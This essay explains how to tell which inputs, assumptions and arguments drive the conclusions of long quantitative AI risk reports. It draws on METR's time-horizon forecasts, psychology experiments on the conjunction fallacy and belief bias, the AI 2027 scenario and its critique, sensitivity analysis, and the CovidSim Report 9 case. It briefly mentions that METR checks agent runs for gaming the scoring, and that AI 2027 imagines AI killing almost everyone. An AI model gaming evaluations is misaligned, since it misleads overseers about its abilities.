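# Detecting Which Considerations Drive the Conclusions of Long Quantitative AI Risk Reports

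## What does it mean for a consideration to drive a report's conclusion?

Quantitative AI risk reports give numerical estimates of how likely, how severe or how soon some harm from artificial intelligence may be. Research nonprofits, AI companies, government institutes and independent forecasters all write them. The estimate may be the chance of a catastrophe or a date, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to take over the work of AI researchers, which is the subject of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The writers usually combine measurements, a mathematical model and their own judgement, add explanation and sometimes a story, and end with a figure that other people then quote without the supporting material.

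A long risk report may give dozens of reasons for its conclusion, and the conclusion may depend heavily on a few of them and hardly at all on the others. A *driving consideration* is an input, assumption, argument or judgement whose change or removal would materially change the conclusion if everything else stayed the same. This definition is counterfactual, so it doesn't depend on how many pages the report spends on the consideration.

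Suppose a report estimates the risk of one kind of disaster by multiplying three probabilities: 0.6 that someone builds a dangerous system, 0.5 that the builders then miss the danger, and 0.4 that, once they have missed it, nobody stops the system in time. The product is 0.12, a risk of 12%. Forty vivid pages, including interviews and a detailed story, support the 0.6, while one sentence supports the 0.4. A reader who finds the forty pages overdone and lowers the 0.6 to 0.5 gets 10%. A reader who is unconvinced by the one sentence and lowers the 0.4 to 0.1 gets 3%.

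Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so the 0.4 has no special role in the formula. The numbers differ in how far each can reasonably move. If the forty pages contain real evidence, they keep the first number near 0.6, and a reader who wanted to reach 3% by changing it alone would have to lower it to 0.15. The one sentence supporting the 0.4 barely constrains it. Long, careful support for a consideration can therefore be why it does not drive the result.

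Whether a change in a report's risk estimate is material depends on the decision the estimate informs. Suppose the estimate is 12%. If a regulator acts on any risk above 5%, a fall to 10% would not change the decision, but a fall to 3% would. If the threshold were 11%, either fall would change it.

Arguments are harder to vary than numbers. The usual test is to remove an argument and ask what the authors would have written without it. This can mislead when either of two arguments would be enough to support the same number. Removing one changes nothing, even though removing both would change a great deal, so a reader has to remove them together.

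### Parameters, percentiles and simulation

In this context, a model is a set of rules that turns inputs into an output, not an AI system such as GPT-5. The numbers inside it are its parameters, and the invented report's model has three. A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form rather than the value of a parameter. The invented report assumes that the disaster can happen only through its three steps. If there is a second route, 12% is too low even if all three parameters are correct, and a reader who adjusts only the parameters won't discover this.

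Authors who are unsure of a quantity often give percentiles. They think the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, or 50th percentile. By their estimate, it has a 20% chance of being below the 20th percentile and a 20% chance of being above the 80th.

Quantitative risk reports commonly use Monte Carlo simulation to get percentiles for an output. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain parameter from a range the authors chose, calculates the output, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the forecast. In the invented example, suppose the first number can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the third anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, with all values in each range equally likely. If only the first varies, the risk runs from 10% to 14%. If only the third varies, it runs from 3% to 21%, with a median of 12% and 5th and 95th percentiles of about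 4% and 20%. Varying both gives a spread only slightly wider than varying the third alone. Formal sensitivity measures turn this kind of comparison into a score for each input.

All ten thousand runs use the same three-step formula and the same hand-picked ranges, so the percentiles reflect the authors' uncertainty about the parameters but not about the formula's structure.

### Time horizon

Many current AI forecasts start from a single measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

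For most tasks, METR's staff hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, they use experts' estimates or times from their own quality checks. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The equation is log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log t, where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are fitted parameters. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the horizon is a/b.

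METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

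That formula makes the structural assumption that task difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

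Forecasters care most about the doubling time, which is how long the best systems take to double their horizon. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have quickened since 2024. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets. The latest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on November 20, 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, it puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, with the strongest models completing tasks that take a person about a working week. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year, about 5.6 doublings, if each rate held.

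| Task set | Models counted | Doubling time | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 36 months |
| 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 31 months |
| 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 24 months |
| 170 tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 20 months |
| 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 16 months |
| November 2026 release | recent models | 3.6 months | 20 months |

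Most of the spread comes from two choices that aren't about AI itself: where to start the trend line and which tasks to include. When the trend is fitted to models since 2023, using the larger task set moves the projected date for a time horizon of one working year about six months earlier. METR traced the change to lower estimates for old systems (two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and higher ones for new systems (GPT-5 rose by 55%), and described the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The new doubling time still fell just inside the old margin of error.

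METR treats each human timing as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no human finished. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a measured 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which would badly damage the claim that AI can now do a week's work. The same error would move the date of the 2,000-hour horizon by only about four months at the current pace. The human timings therefore drive conclusions about what AI can do now but have little effect on forecasts from the same chart. One exception, which ErnestScribbler could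 not test, is that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks.

### What the model yields, what the authors believe, what readers believe

A consideration can drive the model's output, the authors' belief or the reader's belief, and it need not drive all of them.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, shows how the first two can differ. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the recent pace might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. The increase came from her judgement, which a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed.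 Her forecast still turned out to be too low. By early March a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Authors may also hold evidence that readers never see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case than the one it was free to publish. If so, the evaluators and their readers are largely convinced by different things.

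Readers can draw conclusions that a report's authors do not hold. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have cited METR's time-horizon chart as proof that general machine intelligence is close, people worried about AI safety have cited it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and company heads have changed strategy because they think AI might replace whole departments. The chart covers only programming and AI research tasks. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because its tasks are cleaner than real work and come from a few fields, and its human completion times are for people new to the project. The chart's steep line and an unstated premise, that software tasks can stand in for all other work, drive the belief that AI might replace whole departments.

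### Validity, soundness and vividness

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An argument is vivid if it has the psychological effect of holding people's attention and staying in their memory. Experiments are needed to determine whether vivid arguments also persuade people more than they should.

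An argument can be valid and vivid but unsound. For example, one could argue that any AI that completes week-long tasks can do an employee's job, that the newest systems complete week-long tasks, and that they can therefore do an employee's job. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false for the reasons METR gives. Faisal adds that when METR's researchers asked AI systems to design evaluations for them to use, the researchers judged none of the results good enough.

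Another argument is invalid even though its premise is well supported: the horizon grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to early 2025, so it will keep growing until it reaches a working year. In METR's comparison, an exponential curve fitted those years much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But nothing follows about the future unless the trend continues, so the conclusion depends on that missing premise. Careful authors state it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, makes projections of this kind and gives 5th and 95th percentiles from resampling the models 10,000 times (a bootstrap). It describes the dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend does, and notes that the percentile bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

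Sound arguments are often dull. For example, in May 2026 METR's staff added a one-sentence note to their chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks they then had. Any claim that rested on a 30-hour measurement from those tasks was no longer supported.

Most arguments in risk reports support their conclusions only to a degree, so in practice the validity question is how much the premises should raise the probability of the conclusion. Refuting an argument should therefore return its conclusion to the probability that the other evidence supports. If a critic shows that the forty pages in the invented report are worthless, the first number goes back to what a sensible person would have estimated without them, perhaps 0.5, rather than to zero, and the risk is 10%.

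A true conclusion does not show that the argument for it was sound. Someone might have predicted in January 2026 that time horizons would reach 40 hours by the end of the year because they thought the measure was how long an agent can run unattended, and they had watched one run all weekend. By November the prediction looked good, but it still rested on a misunderstanding. Probabilities are even harder to check. The invented report puts the chance of disaster at 12%, and the sceptic puts it at 3%. If the disaster never happens, the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, since the report gave it a probability of 88% and the sceptic gave it 97%. If the disaster does happen, the outcome favours the report by a factor of four, but it doesn't show whether the report's three steps had anything to do with the disaster.

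All this is simple with three numbers on one line, but real reports can run to a hundred pages or more, with code, appendices and judgement-based adjustments, and the consideration that matters may be in any of them. The January update mentions in a single sentence that METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization, a setting that restrains how closely a curve follows the data. The mistake had affected its published horizons, and nobody could have found it by reading the prose. To test one suspect input properly, a reader has to find it, work out which part of the code uses it, rerun the code, and then guess how the authors would have adjusted the new answer, since only they can make that adjustment.

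## Do vivid scenarios and equations persuade people more than they should?

Few readers will rerun a report's code, so most judge its conclusion by how convincing the report seems. Psychologists have tested several features that can make a claim more convincing without making it more likely to be true. Most of their subjects were students or paid online volunteers, and most of the claims had nothing to do with AI. The results therefore show that these features can sway readers of a risk report, but not how often they do.

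### Detailed scenarios

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension, because whenever both happen, a suspension happens. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

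Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts. In the Polish case, Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the causal link, since an invasion gives an obvious reason for a break in diplomatic relations. They tested this idea by asking 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead gave the age of a second, unrelated man, which removed the link, the error rate fell to 29%.

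Scenarios about the future consist largely of such links, and the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the finding to futurists who add many details to their predictions. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against relying on them to estimate its probability.

On a more charitable reading of the Istanbul result, the first group may not have thought of Poland, so its 0.14% was too low. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody gave contradictory estimates. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Similarly, a scenario can justifiably raise a reader's estimate of disaster if it describes a route the reader had overlooked. The reader's estimate for disaster by any route should be at least as high as the estimate for that scenario.

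Later experiments have reproduced the fallacy in some settings and not in others. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a 2001 study that Kahneman had run with a critic. They used 1,032 online participants and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a label. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". A clearer wording gave almost the same figure for the second label, 19.6, although the critic had suspected that people misread the word "and". The fallacy did not appear in a parallel test about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, where the average was 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans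 and artists".

Researchers disagree about what reduces the conjunction fallacy. According to *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, mild incentives lowered the error rate significantly, and letting people consult one or two others lowered it much further. Tversky and Kahneman found no benefit from money. When students bet on rolls of a die, 65% of those who could win $25 chose a sequence that was necessarily less probable than another option, compared with 62% of those who played for no money. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characters but not their errors about a game with poker chips, where they could have calculated the odds.

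Students made this error much less often when the question asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for the percentage of men who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, 25% did, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of a scenario can do something similar by imagining 100 futures, counting those that end in the disaster by any route, and then counting how many of those follow the scenario's route.

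AI researchers have given answers with the same pattern. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies expert opinion on AI, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause that outcome. A smaller survey in 2022 produced the same medians. As in Istanbul, different people answered the two questions, and those who read about loss of control may have considered a route that the others forgot.

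The wording of a question can also change the dates people forecast. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Anyone who quotes one of these years as the view of AI researchers is letting the choice of question drive the conclusion.

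### Vivid writing

The experiments described so far changed the content of a claim by adding an event. Writers can also make a claim more vivid without changing its content, for example by replacing a table with an account of one person's experience. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross proposed that vivid, concrete information influences people more than abstract statements do. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments two years later and found little support for a general effect on persuasion, although there is some evidence that people remember vivid material better.

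Later work did not settle whether vividness persuades people. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) reported that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and that when it does, it can make them either more or less favourable. But *Beyond the obvious*, a paper on how people use information in decisions, cites several experiments in which people gave vivid information disproportionate weight. The evidence that a plausible cause raises people's estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that vivid writing does. Critics of a report's dramatic prose may be looking at the wrong feature, and would do better to list the causal steps that the prose makes seem natural.

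### Equations and agreeable conclusions

Equations can impress readers who are unable to check them. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online marketplace and showed them the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. To one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated study of reaction times, which presented a mathematical model with an equation that made no sense there. Participants rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

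| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is small next to the spread between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Experience of reading research did not protect people, since the effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have protected them, but Eriksson did not test this directly, and people with science degrees differ from others in many ways. The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had built a model, and someone who can't follow a model may reasonably assume that it represents extra work. That assumption was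 false here, though it is usually true of an AI risk report. Even then, the report's conclusion may not depend on the model.

Readers are also less critical of an argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates four short passages written like newspaper articles and asked whether a conclusion followed logically from each. One invalid argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if all addictive things were cigarettes and some other cigarettes were cheap and not addictive. The students accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and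 8% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 92% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but 46% of those with unbelievable ones.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that a conclusion's believability changes how readily people accept an argument, whether valid or invalid, but generally not how well they tell the two apart. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two arguments side by side and picked the valid one, and the bias did not appear. A reader who expects AI to advance quickly could borrow this method by building an argument for a late date with the same form as the report's argument for an early date, then checking whether the two seem equally good.

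### People's reports of their own reasons

People's accounts of what convinced them are unreliable. Evans and colleagues recorded their students' explanations and concluded that some were rationalisations of a decision the student had already made. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many results of this kind. In one of their own experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have influenced them.

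Policy capturing avoids the need to ask. A researcher gives a judge many cases that differ in a few known respects, or cues, collects an estimate for each, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the estimates. Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk of a serious accident at eight imaginary AI companies. The companies cover every combination of three cues: whether the company has a very advanced model (C = 1 if so), whether its security is weak (W = 1), and whether it lacks an outside auditor (N = 1). If the regression gives

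risk in % = 3 + 12C + 4W + N,

then the advanced model adds 12 percentage points and the missing auditor adds one. A forecaster who sincerely says that auditing matters most is wrong about the estimates they have just given. Real judges are less consistent, so the equation fits their estimates only approximately.

In 1972 the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues used this approach on 13 stockbrokers, who judged shares from a set of financial indicators and also said how much weight they gave each one. The stated weights often differed from the inferred ones, and more experienced brokers tended to describe their own weights less accurately.

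The method needs many estimates from the same person, and the cues have to vary separately. If every imaginary company with an advanced model also had weak security, a regression couldn't separate the two effects. A risk report normally gives one estimate about one world, so an outsider can't use the method on its authors unless they agree to judge invented cases too.

### The story and the model in AI 2027

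*AI 2027* combines most of these features. It tells how a fictional American company automates coding in early 2027 and by the end of that year reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Five research supplements and simulation code accompany the story. Titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who wrote a long critique of the model behind the dates, objected that *AI 2027*, unlike other short stories about AI, was "presented as a forecast based on rigorous modelling and data analysis". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this objection in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

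Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described a looser connection in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said they had copied the forecast of computing power straight into the story and taken the AIs' goals from the supplement on AI goals. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards were written later, mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The year 2027 was the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the project began in early 2024. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo felt at the time that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly needed to train it for those. By publication his median had moved later, but the authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work.

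In the online debate over titotal's critique, one commenter reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the scenario. One author said it was false that the models had played no meaningful part, because the team had worked on both in parallel and would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The authors also estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the people who reviewed late drafts of the scenario had looked at the model.

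So the stated support for the date was a model, but the date depended mostly on one person's earlier judgement, which the model's later results did not contradict. This account relies on the authors' memories of their own reasons, the kind of evidence that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. It is stronger than a shopper's explanation, though, because much of it concerns the order in which people wrote documents, which old drafts could confirm.

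Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such forecasts have little value. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI catastrophe need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that detailed public criticism followed by corrections was peer review, and that it had worked. Both kinds of review can find errors in a model, but they can't show whether it was the model that convinced readers.

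AI 2027 was written as a story partly for its effect on readers. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that the writer Scott Alexander had rewritten several drafts to make them more engaging. He also said the title had drawn more attention to the date than the team expected. The added detail made the story less probable. Lifland recalled giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in it. A reader who finds the whole sequence convincing, including those goals, may be making the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul. Concluding only that AI could advance very quickly, which Lifland says is what the team wanted to convey, does not require that mistake.

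The experiments can't show which kind of reader was more common. They give a reason to check the dates separately from the story, but they aren't evidence that this story misled anyone. A direct test would randomly assign readers to the story alone, the supplements alone or both, and ask everyone for a date before and after reading. If people who read only the story changed their dates as much as people who read both, the supplements didn't make the story more persuasive. Another group could read the story with a note that a detailed model supports its dates, but not the model itself. This would measure how much readers trust a calculation they haven't seen.

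## Which inputs move the number?

When a report's conclusion comes from a model, changing the inputs and seeing what happens to the output is a more direct test than asking people what convinced them. Sensitivity analysis does this systematically, measuring how much the output changes as the inputs vary. A Monte Carlo simulation alone shows how uncertain the output is, but not which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues point out in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check on how uncertain a result is. A reader who meets the term in a report should therefore check that the analysis ranks the inputs.

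### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts with every input at its best-guess value. The analyst moves one input to the bottom of its plausible range, then to the top, records the output each time, and resets the input before moving to the next. Analysts usually draw the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, in a chart called a tornado plot because of its shape. In the invented risk report, the bar for the 0.4 (a risk of 3% to 21%) would go above the bar for the 0.6 (10% to 14%). *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status*, a study of COVID-19 in South Korea, has a tornado plot that ranks the 15 parameters with the most influence on the number of infections over four months.

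A tornado plot is easy to interpret because only one input varies at a time, so any change in the output must come from that input. It can mislead when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose Y = X1·X2, where each input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and has a baseline of zero. Varying either input while the other stays at zero leaves Y at zero, so both bars have zero length, even though X1 and X2 alone determine Y, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

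Varying one input at a time can miss important inputs to a risk model when safeguards back each other up. Suppose an accident happens only if a company's monitoring and its shutdown procedure both fail, and the baseline assumes that both work perfectly. Letting either one fail alone leaves the risk at zero, so a tornado plot would show no effect for either.

Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) shows geometrically how few of the possible combinations of inputs an analyst explores by varying one input at a time. If three inputs are scaled to the same range, their possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input to its limit leads to the middle of a face, so every point the analyst tries lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. This sphere fills about 52% of the cube and leaves out the corners, where several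 inputs are extreme at once. The equivalent figure is 16% with five inputs and 0.25% with ten. The analyst explores even less than these figures suggest, because every point lies on one of a few lines through the centre, one for each input.

The unexplored share doesn't measure error, because in a linear model each input has the same effect everywhere and the ten lines are enough. But an analyst who has looked only along those lines can't tell whether the inputs interact.

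Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% had not explored the inputs properly. Saltelli had earlier put the figure at 96% in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). He got that figure by searching papers for the names of better methods, so it probably missed some papers that used basic versions of those methods without naming them. In a 2017 preprint of the review, Saltelli and colleagues suggested several reasons why modellers keep to the simple method, including that models crash more often when many inputs move and that an honest analysis may give a range too wide for the people who commissioned it.

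### First-order and total-effect indices

Better methods vary all the inputs together and then divide up the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from its mean. The *first-order index* of an input is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average output when input X_i is fixed and all the others vary. The numerator measures how much that average changes with X_i.

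The *total-effect index* also includes the variance that an input produces jointly with others:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_~i]) / Var(Y)

Here X_~i stands for every input except X_i. The fraction is the share of variance that learning all the other inputs would remove, so T_i is the share that would remain.

In the product example, each input has a mean of zero and a mean square of 1/3, so Y has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Whatever value X1 takes, the positive and negative values of X2 cancel out, so E[Y | X1] is always zero and the first-order index of X1 is 0. The total-effect index of X1 is 1, because E[Y | X2] is also always zero and X2 alone therefore explains none of the variance. X2 has the same two scores. A reader with only the first-order indices would wrongly conclude, as with the tornado plot, that neither input matters, even though all the inputs were varied.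 A reader needs an input's total-effect index before deciding to ignore it.

Analysts estimate both indices by running the model many times. They make two tables, A and B, each with N rows of randomly drawn inputs and a column for each input. For every input i they also make a table A_i, which is a copy of A with column i taken from B. Then they run the model, f, on every row:

S_i ≈ mean[f(B) · (f(A_i) − f(A))] / Var(Y)

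T_i ≈ mean[(f(A) − f(A_i))²] / (2 · Var(Y))

Matching rows of A and A_i differ only in input i, so the squared difference between their outputs shows the effect of changing that input with the others held at that row's values. Matching rows of B and A_i share only input i, so any correlation between their outputs must come from it. In the product example, the average squared difference is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Half of that is 1/9, the whole variance of Y, so the total-effect index is again 1. With ten inputs and 1,000 rows, the method takes 12,000 runs.

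For the invented report, with the middle number fixed at 0.5, the scores can be calculated exactly:

| Input | Range | Risk when it alone varies | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the system | 0.5 to 0.7 | 10% to 14% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 0.1 to 0.7 | 3% to 21% | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The tornado plot would have been good enough here, because the baseline is far from zero and interactions between inputs account for only 1% of the variance.

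### CovidSim and Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a group at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), which became known as Report 9. The group used CovidSim, a simulation of individual people that it had developed for influenza. The model assigns people to households, schools and workplaces, and the virus spreads through contacts there and in the wider community.

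With no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The group then modelled milder measures, which it called mitigation: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s apart from others. These halved the projected deaths, but patients at the peak would still have needed about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Ferguson and colleagues therefore preferred suppression, which means cutting contacts across the whole population until each infected person infects fewer than one other. Britain locked down about a week later.

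Ferguson and colleagues reported that the relative effectiveness of the policies barely depended on the rule for triggering the measures, the share of infected people who die (between 0.25% and 1.0%), or R0, the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune (between 2.0 and 2.6).

Outsiders could not check this at first. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*, a May 2020 paper on justifying trust in such simulations, quotes Neil Ferguson, the group's leader, as saying the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". Imperial later released a version of the code and files for reproducing Report 9's tables.

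As part of a programme to help with pandemic modelling, the Royal Society asked Peter Coveney of University College London to check the model. CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in Covid-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) describes the resulting study, whose first author was Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. The team reproduced Report 9's results exactly with the original code, though only on one cloud computing service, and did most of its analysis on the newer public version.

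The public version's input files contained 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, had no role in these runs. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the team chose 60 that might matter and gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, treating all values in the range as equally likely. Three exploratory rounds narrowed these to 19. The team used an adaptive method because trying every combination of even three values for 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. The method starts with one run at the default values and fits a simple approximation to the model. It then tries new values, finds the input for which the approximation predicts the model's output worst, adds runs that vary that input, and repeats. Inputs that make little difference stay near their defaults.

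The team then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two lockdown scenarios. In both, schools and universities closed and everyone had to keep their distance when weekly intensive-care admissions rose above one threshold, and these measures stopped when admissions fell below another. One scenario had strict thresholds and the other had loose ones.

| | Strict scenario | Loose scenario |
|---|---|---|
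| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Admissions that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Variance from the top three inputs, separately | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance from all 19 inputs, separately | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Spread of the output divided by average spread of the inputs | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The three most influential inputs were how long people are infected before they become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how long people with symptoms take to isolate. The first mattered mainly early in the epidemic. CWI notes that government policy can influence the other two, which concern behaviour. So while more research would reduce a policymaker's uncertainty about the virus, clearer rules or sick pay might reduce the uncertainty about isolation.

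The widely quoted finding that CovidSim magnifies uncertainty by up to 300%, or about threefold, comes from the last row of the table. Spread here means the standard deviation divided by the mean. Much simpler models would have a similar ratio, because it compares the combined effect of 19 inputs with the average uncertainty of one. For example, multiplying nine independent inputs, each as uncertain as CovidSim's were on average, gives a ratio of 3.2. The ratio by itself is therefore not evidence of a flaw in the code, but it does show that a single run was a poor guide to the number of deaths.

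### What the study meant for the advice

Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. Coveney's team got about 15,000 on average, and more than 40,000 for some combinations of inputs, according to Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020). Report 9's figure was near the bottom of the likely range. In the loose scenario, a single run with Report 9's values took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, while runs with other plausible values took under 200.

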